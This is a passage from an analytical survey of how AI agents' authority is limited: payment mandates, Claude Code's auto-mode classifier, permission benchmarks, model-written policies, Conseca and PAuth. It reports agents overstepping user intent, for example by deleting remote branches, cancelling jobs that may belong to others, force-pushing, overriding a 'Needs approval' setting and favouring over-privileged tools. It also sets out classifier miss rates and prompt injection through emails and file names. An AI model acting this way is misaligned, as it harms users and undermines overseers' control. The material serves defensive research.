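The researchers could find no complete public deployment of AP2, so they ran their demonstrations on a testbed they had built. The result shows that this can happen but not that it is common, and the example requires both a dishonest seller and a weak consent check inside the agent. Still, this kind of manipulation of the draft may be hard to detect in advance. The researchers wrote a scanner to find their 48 threats in other people's software, and it missed this one in every run on the multi-agent version of their testbed.

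The catalogue also includes a failure that can happen even when the seller is honest. When the user hasn't given a limit, the agent fills one in without asking, and the mandate comes out too broad. This is not among the eight high-risk threats, but the researchers based their scores on what an attacker could do, so the scores are a poor guide to how often an honest agent guesses too broad a limit. Such guesses could easily turn out to be more common than attacks.

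Aviv and colleagues would likewise let a seller's text supply a price but not raise a limit. They also want the trusted surface to reject any maximum above the user's own limit, and any mandate without a payee restriction unless the user explicitly agreed to that. These rules are sensible, but the trusted surface can check the maximum against the user's limit only if it knows that the user said $50. In AP2 the agent writes the draft, and here it wrote $80. The user's words would have to reach the trusted surface by a route that the agent can't influence. FluxA's MandateFence attempts a similar check.

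### When the screen and the mandate differ

The camera buyer could at least see the limit they were signing. In a related failure, the user approves what the screen shows, but the resulting signature is on something different.

In AP2's sample request for buying a $150 rabbit, the agent assembles two separate objects, so what the user sees could differ from what the user signs. One object is for the confirmation screen and contains the shop's name, the amount "USD 150.00" and a table listing one adult Holland Lop. The other contains the mandates, with the amount as 15000 and the cart as an encoded string that a person can't read. The two match in the example. AP2 requires the trusted surface to show the content of the mandate, but the document doesn't explain how the surface should confirm that the objects agree, so that check depends on whoever builds it.

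Aviv and colleagues describe several ways the limit a user sees can differ from the one that is enforced. A summary can differ from the mandate's actual fields, or the trusted surface can receive one value while the verifier later uses another. An attacker could also take over the approval screen and show the user a decoy. To prevent misleading summaries, they propose that the trusted surface sign only the exact data it has displayed. If software generates the screen from the mandate itself, nobody can attach a $50 summary to an $80 limit.

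Missing limits need extra care because a screen that lists every constraint shows nothing where one is absent. The researchers want the trusted surface to state when a mandate has no payee restriction and to show the exact maximum price rather than a general range.

Even a perfect display would show the camera buyer only the $80 limit and the seller's explanation for it. The buyer would have a better reason to refuse if a note beside the limit showed that they had said $50 and that the other $30 came from the seller.

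### Hard and escalating constraints

*Problem Statement* (Yossif, 2026) sets out what any mandate system would need to do, for payments or other actions, but defines no mechanism. Like Sato's, the July 2026 document is an internet draft and an individual submission.

Yossif starts from the gap between authorization, when the principal is present and sets limits, and execution, when only the agent is there. Execution may come much later and involve thousands of actions. A valid login at that point proves that somebody authorized the agent, but not that the principal's limits allow this particular action. Ordinary access tokens permit whole categories of operation, so they don't distinguish a $20 payment from a $20,000 one. A log doesn't help either, since the system that acted writes it afterwards. AP2 does carry the limits through to execution, but only for payments, and agents also export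 data, change settings and send messages.

The draft divides constraints into two classes, hard and escalating. An action that breaks a hard constraint is outside the mandate, with no exceptions. An action that crosses an escalating constraint goes back to the principal for a new decision. The paper order came to $202 with delivery, so it fails if the $200 cap is hard. If the cap is escalating, the order goes back to the manager, who can approve the extra $2.

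Yossif lists six requirements. The first five are mandatory, and the last is a recommendation:

- A cryptographic link ties the details of each action to the constraints that the principal signed.
- Somebody other than the agent can determine whether the action is within those constraints, and every verifier gets the same answer.
- If the action breaks a hard constraint, or the verifier can't confirm the link, the system treats the action as unauthorised.
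- The check produces evidence that an outsider can verify without trusting the system that carried out the action.
- The method doesn't depend on one network protocol, agent framework or data format.
- The system can return a single action to the principal without asking about every action.

AP2 goes some way towards the first four for payments, but its standard constraints are all hard. A user can't specify, for example, that the agent should ask about anything over $150. The nearest equivalent is the error that brings the user back when a verifier can't evaluate a constraint, but that depends on what the verifier's software supports, not on when the user wanted to be consulted. Escalation would also have difficulties, as Yossif acknowledges. If the threshold is too low, the user would have to approve every action, and if it is too high, only the hard constraints would protect them.

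The draft leaves open how the constraints are written and puts their format and vocabulary outside its scope. Its list of dangers includes constraints that someone widens after the user signs, but not constraints that were already too wide at signing. A system could meet all six requirements and still approve the $80 camera. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) calculates how much a compromised agent could misspend within a signed batch of payments. It likewise calls inferring the limits from ordinary language "a separate, unvalidated step".

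The two classes would be more useful combined with source labels. By default, software could make stated limits hard and inferred ones escalating. If the agent had guessed one brand of paper and Hartley had only another, the manager would get a question instead of a refusal. But this helps only when the guess is too narrow. If an inferred limit is too wide, the agent can make a purchase the manager doesn't want without asking her.

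### Who bears the loss

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, describes an agent that plans a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorised every payment, and every seller delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who also founded an AI company, writes that existing dispute procedures may offer some remedy, but that no rule settles who bears the loss when the agent's judgement was at fault. The loss could fall on the user who gave an ambiguous instruction, the company whose model misread it, or a seller whose own agent talked the buyer's agent into worse terms.

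OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, reduces the problem for now by requiring the user to approve every purchase. According to Wagman, its terms leave delivery and returns to the sellers and keep the usual card protections.

AP2 leaves the rules for disputes to others, but its documentation suggests that a card network could compare the disputed purchase with the checkout mandate the user signed. This works well if the agent went beyond the mandate. But if the agent misread the user's request when drafting the mandate and then stayed within it, the purchase matches, and the signed mandate counts as evidence against the user.

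PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the card networks' joint standards body, is developing a way for the parties to a payment to see what the consumer authorised an agent to do. Merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange this information today. The framework would help most in disputes over misread requests if it separated the consumer's own limits from those the agent added.

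Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop, the agent's provider and the payment service may all have accurate records, but none of them links the charge to the task. The article proposes that the provider keep the original request and turn it into limits that other companies can enforce, such as a 15-minute search with no purchase. The user would approve these limits before the agent starts, and anyone settling a dispute could compare them with the request. If the shop had required an AP2 mandate, the order would presumably have failed, because the user never signed one. But a mandate alone wouldn't help a user who wanted to buy a shirt and got the wrong one.

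The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would cover part of this. It would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions, and would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority. As Fortune points out, it would not expressly require evidence that links different companies' records.

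Wagman wants rules that allocate losses in advance, for example to whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Similarly, when the card industry introduced chips, whichever party had not adopted them bore certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave it a strong reason to upgrade. For mandates, the same reasoning would put pressure on the agent's provider, because it can easily record which values its model guessed, while the user cannot reconstruct this later. A provider without such a record would have a weak case for making the user who signed pay for a booking on the wrong weekend. Its case would be stronger if the screen had marked the dates as a guess and the user approved them anyway, at least if people notice such marks.

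## Targets the agent picks for itself: Claude Code's auto mode

Under AP2, a shopping agent can collect its guesses in one draft for the user to sign. A coding agent guesses as it works, each time it picks a file to delete or a server to restart, so the user can't review all its guesses at once. Claude Code originally dealt with this by asking the user before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and one way to avoid them was to turn off permission checks altogether.

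In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. It has been the default for new sessions on most subscription plans since August (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The software blocks any action that the second model rejects. This is looser than an enforcement point in the strict sense, because a model makes the decision and its rules are written in ordinary prose. But the rules are unusually strict about values that the agent chose itself.

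### Two guesses from the incident log

Anthropic has published examples adapted from its internal log of agent misbehavior. In one, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computing cluster. The agent queried the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job may not have been the one the user meant and could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic categorizes the case as "agent-inferred parameters".

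The agent could have resolved "my job" by looking it up by owner, if the cluster recorded who owned each job and the user had only one running. It matched names instead, so the target was a guess, even though it came from a real list.

The other case involves branches, which are separate lines of work in a code project. Programmers keep local branches on their own machines and remote ones on a server that colleagues may share. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". It listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match the ones it considered old, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches, in which case the agent assumed more authority than the user had given it, for a deletion that is hard to undo.

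### Unauthorised until the user says otherwise

Auto mode's instructions to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, address both cases. The user must have authorised the action itself, not just the goal it serves, and whatever the agent chose on its own is "unauthorized until the user says otherwise". By this rule, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an instruction.

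That is stricter than agency law, which lets a human agent do whatever they reasonably understand to be incidental to the job. The rule would be unworkable if it covered every action, because a coding agent chooses nearly every command itself. Auto mode therefore applies it only to actions that could do real harm. Reading and searching files needs no review, for example, so the agent can choose its own search terms. When an action does need review, the classifier checks it against more than twenty block rules, which cover things like destroying data or interfering with other people's work. It then considers exceptions to those rules and whether the user asked for the action, which should keep the agent from choosing for itself what to delete.

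When an action is blocked, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This reduces interruptions, but the user may not hear about a wrong guess until the agent has tried several alternatives.

### What the classifier can and can't read

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands it is trying to run. Anthropic removes everything the agent writes in its own words, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier by claiming, for instance, that the user had implicitly approved something. It also removes the results that tools return, because an attacker could hide instructions in web pages and files.

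Anthropic admits that this has a drawback. If the user never mentioned "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a query or made it up. The company accepts this gap in provenance in return for robustness against hidden instructions.

The classifier can recognise a stated field by finding the name in the user's messages, but it cannot tell a resolved field from an invented one. If the agent had looked up the user's jobs by owner and found exactly one, its command would still have contained an identifier the user never typed, and the classifier would have had the same reason to block it. Systems that label each argument, such as IntentFlow, are meant to preserve the distinction between resolved and invented fields.

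Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it do worse on a test of overeager actions, possibly because a longer transcript is harder for it to process. Anthropic reports these additions as one change, so the test doesn't show the effect of the tool results alone. When given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

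### Nine misses out of 52

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that errs on the side of blocking. If the first stage would block an action, the second analyzes the same evidence at greater length and decides whether to block it.

Anthropic published an evaluation of this arrangement in March 2026. On 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones, or about 40. On 52 real overeager actions, it missed 17 percent, or about nine. The first stage alone would have missed 6.6 percent of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless calls. The second stage therefore prevented about 800 needless blocks but added about five misses.

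In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted what the company calls "approval-shaped evidence" without checking how much the user had approved. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR". A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change awaiting review. The agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch on the server and can destroy work. The user had not mentioned force-pushing. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session.

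The $200 cap on printer paper failed in much the same way when the translator applied it to each order. Anthropic has tried rewording the classifier's instructions but hasn't found a fix that does more good than harm.

Even if the 52 actions had been a random sample, nine misses would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. But each action came from a session in which an employee refused it or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample wasn't random and leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and compare different inputs, which may make the result look better than it would on new cases. The explanation for the misses is believable but needs a larger test, because if "most" of the misses means most of nine, it could rest on as few as five actions.

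Users also can't tell from the 17 percent figure how often to expect trouble, because that depends on how often the agent attempts something it shouldn't. If one action in 1,000 were overeager, then 10,000 actions would include ten overeager ones. The classifier would stop about eight and miss two, while blocking 40 harmless actions. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

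### When one agent instructs another

Claude Code can hand part of a task to a subagent, a second agent that works on its own and reports back. The main agent writes the subagent's instructions, which take the place of the user's message inside the subagent. Any choice the main agent has made then looks like something the user requested.

Suppose the user says "cancel my job", and the main agent picks job 4819 and tells a subagent to cancel it. A classifier that sees only the subagent's session has no reason to block the subagent's cancel command, because it follows a message naming that job. The target was an inferred field in the main session but becomes a stated field in the subagent's, even though the user has said nothing new.

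Anthropic responds by running the classifier when the main agent hands over a task. At that point the classifier can still compare "cancel my job" with the task the main agent has written, and detect that the number 4819 came from the agent. If the classifier rejects the task, the subagent never starts. The classifier runs again when the subagent finishes, because something the subagent read along the way may have misdirected it. This time it reviews all of the subagent's actions and, if it finds a problem, adds a warning to the report that goes back to the main agent.

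According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the classifier now also reviews Claude's messages to other agents before delivery. These checks are a reasonable substitute for a provenance label, but they have to catch the problem when the message passes between agents. A label attached to the job number would still show, several agents later, that the user never chose it.

### AmPermBench

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests like the two from Anthropic's log. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts covering four tasks: cancelling cluster jobs, deleting branches, deleting stored files and restarting services. For each task, the researchers varied the request in three ways and used every combination. The table shows the wording for cancelling jobs.

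| What varies | Levels | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| How directly the user asks | 4 | "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a" | "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention" |
| How many targets the words could cover | 4 | One named job | Every stale job in "ticket range 48xx", without the word "my" |
| What is at stake | 2 | The development queue | The production queue |

Each prompt has an answer key listing the targets the agent may touch. The wrong targets closely resemble the right ones. For example, when the user asks about ticket 4812 in the development queue, the agent may cancel job-dev-4812-a but must leave alone job-dev-4812-s, which belongs to someone else. An agent that picks the closest name could easily cancel the wrong job.

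The researchers ran the prompts in April 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier reviewed 160 actions, of which 91 went beyond what the answer key permitted. It let through 64 of those 91 (70.3 percent) and blocked 22 of the 69 permitted actions (31.9 percent). Its block rate for actions that were not permitted was therefore 29.7 percent, almost the same as for permitted ones, which suggests that it barely distinguished between the two on these prompts.

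Higher stakes made the classifier block more actions but did not make it much more accurate. It blocked 14 actions in the low-impact settings, 8 of them correctly, and 35 in the high-impact settings, 19 of them correctly. The directness of the request had no clear effect.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 70.3 percent with Anthropic's 17 percent. Anthropic's set came from ordinary work, where an agent occasionally goes too far, while every AmPermBench prompt is close to the limit of what the user allowed. The study also used one model, one run per prompt and simulated systems. Another model judged each action against the key, and a human reviewer agreed with 44 of 50 of its judgments. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes a broader benchmark of 69 tasks, each based on a documented incident or a tool's official documentation.

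### Limits that nobody had stated

The answer key is stricter than the requests. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 prompts on newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code's classifier let through 13 of 24 forbidden actions and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones. But across the three agents, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. For example, one prompt asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, a limit the prompt never mentioned.

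This changes what a miss means, because no classifier could have derived most of these limits from the prompt alone, even though Ji and colleagues describe the key as a mechanical application of the limits in the prompt. Auto mode's rule would still justify blocking the missed actions, since the user hadn't named the targets, but it would also justify blocking many of the permitted actions for the same reason. The rule separates what the user said from what the agent guessed, without distinguishing good guesses from bad ones.

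Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which owner, environment and software component the agent could touch. They resubmitted the recorded actions to each product's own check with and without that sentence.

| Product | Forbidden actions let through: original request | With the scope stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
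| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which a simple change in caution couldn't achieve. Using a stronger model didn't reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code, and it reduced them for Claude Code only because the stronger model refused to answer, which the software treats as a block. The percentages for Claude Code are rough because they rest on 24 forbidden actions, and three rounds of decisions on those actions under the original requests gave 13, 10 and 16 misses.

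The agents also behaved better when they were told the limits. In 384 new runs with the scope stated, no agent proposed a forbidden action, and the share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the right state rose from 25 to 94 percent. These are best-case results, because Yang and colleagues took the stated limits from the answer key. A real user would have to think of the right limits, and the researchers didn't test incomplete or mistaken ones.

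The study also measures the effect of hiding tool results from the classifier, as Anthropic does. A command to cancel a job often contains only an identifier, while the job's owner appears in the result of an earlier query, so a classifier that can't see that result has trouble applying a rule about ownership. The researchers had nine models judge the same actions with a common procedure based on Qwen Code's check. When the models were given the scope but no tool results, they missed 60 percent of the forbidden job cancellations. They missed 4 percent when they could also read the tool results. The experiment had no attacker planting text in those results, however, so it doesn't measure how much protection Anthropic gains by hiding them.

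### What has changed since March

Several of Anthropic's later rules deal with evidence that looks like approval. As of November 2026, Anthropic says an approval has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" doesn't lift the block, because it doesn't name a branch. An approval also covers only one action unless the user says it is a standing one. In its guide to configuring auto mode, Anthropic adds that "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does.

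The rules for "cancel my job" are now more specific too. The agent may delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session. For other jobs on a shared cluster, the classifier blocks commands that affect anything beyond what the user named. This gives "my job" a workable meaning in the most common harmless case, where the agent is cleaning up jobs it created.

Users can state prohibitions too. If someone writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier is supposed to block deployments until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent judges that the condition has been met. The classifier finds the prohibition in the conversation each time instead of storing it as a rule, so compaction can remove it, as apparently happened to Summer Yue's instruction about her inbox. For anyone who needs a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which ordinary software enforces.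 Some actions stay blocked even if the user approves them in conversation. To send secrets to an outside service, for instance, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Anthropic has restored a little of the missing context without showing the classifier everything the agent reads. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks the state of the project and passes the result to the classifier. Companies can also write code that attaches a note to a tool's result for the classifier to read. Such a note could presumably identify the owner of each job, which was missing from the cancellation commands that Yang and colleagues studied.

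The August announcement doesn't repeat the test on real overeager actions, so it's hard to tell how much the new rules help. Anthropic does report a study with 1,053 paid testers and an analysis of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In the analysis, a model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. That is encouraging, but users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

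Auto mode encourages Claude to keep going without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or a stored procedure calls for them. This works against the most effective fix in these studies. Yang and colleagues recommend asking when the scope is unclear. The user could have answered "Only yours, or everyone's?" in a few seconds, and the reply would have given the classifier a limit in the user's own words.

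## When a model writes the policy that governs it

Anthropic wrote auto mode's block rules, so the coding agent doesn't set them. But a company can't write rules in advance for everything a user might ask, so many systems have a model write a new policy for each task. In some of these systems, the same model also acts under the policy. An enforcement point applies a constraint the model wrote for itself as strictly as any other, which makes it easy to overestimate the protection the constraint provides.

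### What enforcement guarantees

Let *U* be the set of actions that the principal would authorise if somebody asked her about each one, and *P*, as before, the set that the policy permits. A working enforcement point guarantees that every action the agent takes is in *P*. The principal needs every action to be in *U*, and that follows only if

$$P \subseteq U$$

The enforcement point doesn't ensure that the policy faithfully represents what the user intends. Palumbo and colleagues explicitly assume that it does for FORGE, and their guarantee doesn't cover an unsafe action that the policy permits.

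When a model writes its own constraint, whether *P* lies inside *U* depends on how the model reads the request. Suppose the office manager asks for paper from "our usual supplier", and the model mistakenly takes this to mean Meridian Paper instead of Hartley. It writes a policy that names Meridian, then orders from Meridian. The order matches the policy because both came from the same mistake, so the match shows only that the model followed its own plan.

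Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, use the term "authorship hazard" for the risk that agents subject to a policy also "write the norms that bind them". They study dataspaces, in which companies share data under contracts that software enforces. When a duty to hide certain fields was only text in a prompt, the fields reached the model in all 105 test cases. When software compiled the duty into a constraint on tool calls, the fields reached the model in none of them. But in seven cases where the value was outside the fields that the constraint named, it reached the model every time.

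Lee and Lee define the author of a policy as whoever makes it binding, even if someone else wrote the text. An agent may therefore draft a policy, but only a human approver can publish it. They prove that under this arrangement nothing the agent does can add to its own permissions, but they caution against reading too much into the proof, because the agent can still influence what the approver publishes. With no filter on drafts, 75 of 90 single edits changed what the policy authorised or required.

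Even a correct policy's limits can be lost before enforcement. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues the agent a credential that says only "may send mail". The mail service checks the credential properly but would deliver any message to anyone. Software can in principle detect this loss by comparing the credential with the policy, but it can't check in the same way whether *P* lies inside *U*, because *U* isn't written down anywhere.

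### The same misreading twice

A model-written policy can permit too much because its author misread the request the same way the agent did, because outside text influenced the author, or because the author benefits from a loose limit. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests and misreads 100. If it also writes each policy from the same reading, the enforcement point catches none of the 100, because each policy repeats the agent's mistake. Suppose instead that a separate translator writes the policies and also misreads 100 requests. It makes the same mistake as the agent on 40 of them, and the agent read the other 60 correctly. The table assumes that each policy permits only the action that fits its author's reading of the request.

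| Outcome | The agent writes the policy | A separate translator writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action blocked | 0 | 60 |
| Wrong action carried out | 100 | 40 |
| Correct action carried out | 900 | 840 |
| Correct action blocked | 0 | 60 |

The translator lowers the share of executed actions that are wrong from 10 percent to about 4.5 percent. But it blocks 120 actions, half of them correct, and the software has no way to separate these from the wrong ones. If the agent misreads *a* requests, the translator misreads *t*, and *s* of these mistakes coincide, the check catches *a* − *s* errors and wrongly blocks *t* − *s* correct actions. A more accurate translator therefore reduces false alarms, but it catches more errors only if *s* falls too.

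The figure of 40 is invented. If the two models made mistakes independently, they would both misread only about ten requests in 1,000, and not always in the same way. There is good reason to expect more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On one set of questions, each with three wrong choices, random guessing would have produced agreement a third of the time, but two closely related Llama models agreed 97 percent of the time. Errors were more alike between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. These results don't tell us what *s* would be here, because the tasks didn't involve writing policies. Councilman and colleagues' file-copying request, which all six models misread in the same way, was much closer to policy writing.

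### Contaminated input and an author with something to gain

If an attacker controls text that the model writing the policy reads, the attacker can choose how the model misreads it. In Lee and Lee's setting, an agent reads a company's old database to draft the policy for sharing it. Another company, whose own agents the policy will restrict, could hide an instruction in a column name or a sample value. The drafting agent and the restricted agents are different programs, but Lee and Lee treat them as one party because the same attacker can influence both. Having a different model draft the policy doesn't help if that model reads the same hidden instruction.

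A model under pressure to finish tasks can also benefit from writing itself a loose policy, even without bad intentions, because generous limits let it finish more of them. Two studies of tool choice offer some indirect evidence that models would favour such policies. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tests whether agents choose a more powerful tool when a less powerful one would do. Mainstream models commonly chose the more powerful tool, and did so more often after a tool had failed temporarily. General safety training didn't reliably prevent this. A follow-up, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), found that labelling each tool with its privilege often only delayed the switch to a stronger one. Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege. Neither study tested policy writing, but a model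 that chooses a stronger tool than it needs would presumably also allow that tool in a policy it wrote for itself.

A model can also gain extra authority through its choice of plan, even if it writes no loose rules. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways of preparing a report. One processes approved records on the user's own machine, and the other retrieves more data and sends it to an outside analysis service. A policy that grants the second plan only the permissions it needs can still allow far more disclosure than the task requires. They propose that the agent first look for an adequate plan that fits within its existing permissions, and ask for more only if it finds none. This helps, but somebody would still have to check that the agent searched properly.

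### How often a model writes the policy

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that adapt an agent's permissions to the individual user. In seven, a model predicts the policy from the user's request or other context, and in four, a model compiles it from rules the user wrote. One system does both, so a model derives the policy in ten. Five of those ten then enforce the policy with ordinary code, and this strict check can hide a bad guess by the model. Compiled policies are safer because somebody can compare them with the user's rules, while a predicted policy can only be compared with a request that may leave most of the policy's fields unspecified.

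The count of ten may be slightly too low for current designs, because the survey classifies Progent by an earlier version, which it lists under user-written rules. In the current version, described in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the first policy from the user's task and proposes changes as the work goes on.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Most relied on asking the user at least some of the time. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, the researchers found no way to set permissions. They couldn't see how these products represent limits internally, so the survey doesn't establish how often a model writes those limits.

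One finding comes close, though. The researchers set Claude's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", and Claude created a draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the request as needing no approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the prompt, so an inference had overridden the user's explicit setting. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the log entry is stronger, and the researchers reproduced the result at least three times.

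### Conseca: writing the policy before reading the mail

One remedy for contaminated input is to write the policy before the agent reads anything from outside. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google research prototype that does this. A model receives the user's request, tool descriptions, and information the developer has marked as trusted, such as the date and the user's address list. It then writes a policy with a short reason for each limit. Ordinary code checks each of the agent's actions against the policy, while the agent can read emails and files that the policy model never sees.

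In the paper's example, Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. The policy forbids deleting mail and permits sending it only if the sender is Alice, the recipient has a work address, and the subject contains the word "urgent". Alice never mentioned the subject line, but if a colleague writes "Server down" and the agent answers under the same subject, Conseca blocks the reply. The recipient limit is too loose. Its stated reason is that the recipient must be on the list of work addresses, but the pattern accepts any address containing "@work.com". Conseca leaves it to experts, or perhaps software, to make sure that the reasons match the limits.

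This design gives the best reply to the circularity argument. A model that writes the policy at the start has read only the principal's request and some trusted records. By the time it acts, it may have read 50 emails, one of them from an attacker. Even if the same model writes the policy and acts under it, the policy commits it to a plan that the attacker could not influence. In the example of 1,000 requests, a self-authored policy catches none of the 100 misreadings, but it can still block an instruction that arrives later in an email, because that instruction was not part of the model's interpretation of the request.

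Tests support this. Tsai and Bagdasarian put an email in the inbox with an instruction to forward all messages about urgent security problems. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise mail. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. That test used a single planted message, but Progent, which also starts from a model-written policy, reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on another.

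In a small test, Conseca's protection reduced task completion modestly. Out of 20 tasks, the agent completed an average of 14.0 with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none under a fixed policy that forbade every change. The test used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now very old, so a current model would probably do better under all four conditions.

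Tsai and Bagdasarian name two fundamental limits. The policy is only as good as the model's interpretation of what the user wants, and the model can't predict actions that depend on text it isn't allowed to read. For a request to "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", the model has to write a policy without seeing the tasks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the first point more sharply, objecting that Conseca implicitly assumes the policy generator is safe.

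What counts as trusted is also a judgement. Conseca's prototype trusts file and folder names, so an attacker who gets the user to save an attachment under a carefully chosen name might still get instructions to the policy model. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge a similar risk with email addresses, which can be long enough to contain instructions.

### Choosing the tools in advance

A simpler way to commit early is to have a model choose which tools the agent will need and withhold the rest. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) includes a prompt for doing this in a component of a system called AgentSandbox. The prompt instructs a model to allow the tools the task explicitly requires, limit their parameters, and restrict the agent further if the request looks risky.

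For the paper order, the model might allow the tools that search a catalogue and place an order, but not the one that sends email. A hidden instruction on a supplier's page to email out the vendor list would then fail. But unless the model also limits the parameters, the ordering tool still accepts any supplier, quantity and address, so the policy wouldn't stop an order that misreads "our usual supplier". The list also has to be complete before the work begins. If it leaves out a tool the agent turns out to need, the task stops, so a model inclined to finish the task has a reason to list too many.

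### PAuth: a separate reading on every server

PAuth takes the policy out of the agent's hands altogether. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, start, like Yossif, from the breadth of ordinary access tokens. OAuth, the standard that many websites use when an app asks for access to an account, can let an agent make transfers but doesn't ordinarily limit it to "$100 to Bob". In PAuth, the user signs the text of the task, and each website involved works out for itself which calls to expect:

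1. The website's own model translates the signed text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model sees the task and the tool descriptions but no outside data.
2. Ordinary code extracts the part of the program that determines each call to that website. Sharma and colleagues call this a slice.
3. When the agent makes a call, the website compares it with the slice. Other websites sign the values they return, so the agent can't alter them.
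4. If the call doesn't match, the website asks the user.

Suppose the user writes that the agent should pay a quarter of their Citi card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Citi returns a signed balance of $1,200. Chase checks that this is over $1,000, divides it by four and accepts a $300 payment to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay somebody called John, Chase asks the user first. The user never had to state the $300 figure or approve it separately.

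Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks. As originally worded, 71 went through without a question. The other 29 left something out or referred to another document, so PAuth asked the user. After the researchers rewrote those tasks to include the missing details, all 100 went through. PAuth also stopped all 634 calls that changed an amount or recipient, skipped a condition or used the wrong tool.

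The result is impressive for complete requests, but Sharma and colleagues assume that the request is unambiguous, that the website's model translates it correctly, and that the user carefully reviews each task before signing. One original task was to "check and update my rent payment for the next month". The rewritten version sets the payment to 1,200.00, a number the researchers supplied. In practice, the agent would fill such gaps by rewriting the task and highlighting the new details before the user signs it. The highlighting is a rudimentary provenance label, but once the user signs, every website treats the agent's guess as the user's instruction.

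Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors will nearly always cause an unnecessary question, since a wrong slice would permit a bad call only if the two happened to match. They consider this extremely unlikely because there are so many possible account numbers and amounts. The argument works well for an attacker's account number, which the website's model has no reason to produce. It fails for an ordinary misreading, because the agent and the website read the same sentence and may well make the same mistake. In another task, the user asks the agent to "refund that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The bank's slice takes the first recent incoming payment of 10.00 and permits a refund to its sender. If two people had each sent 10.00, the agent could easily pick the same payment, and the bank would approve the refund without a question even if the friend had sent the other one.

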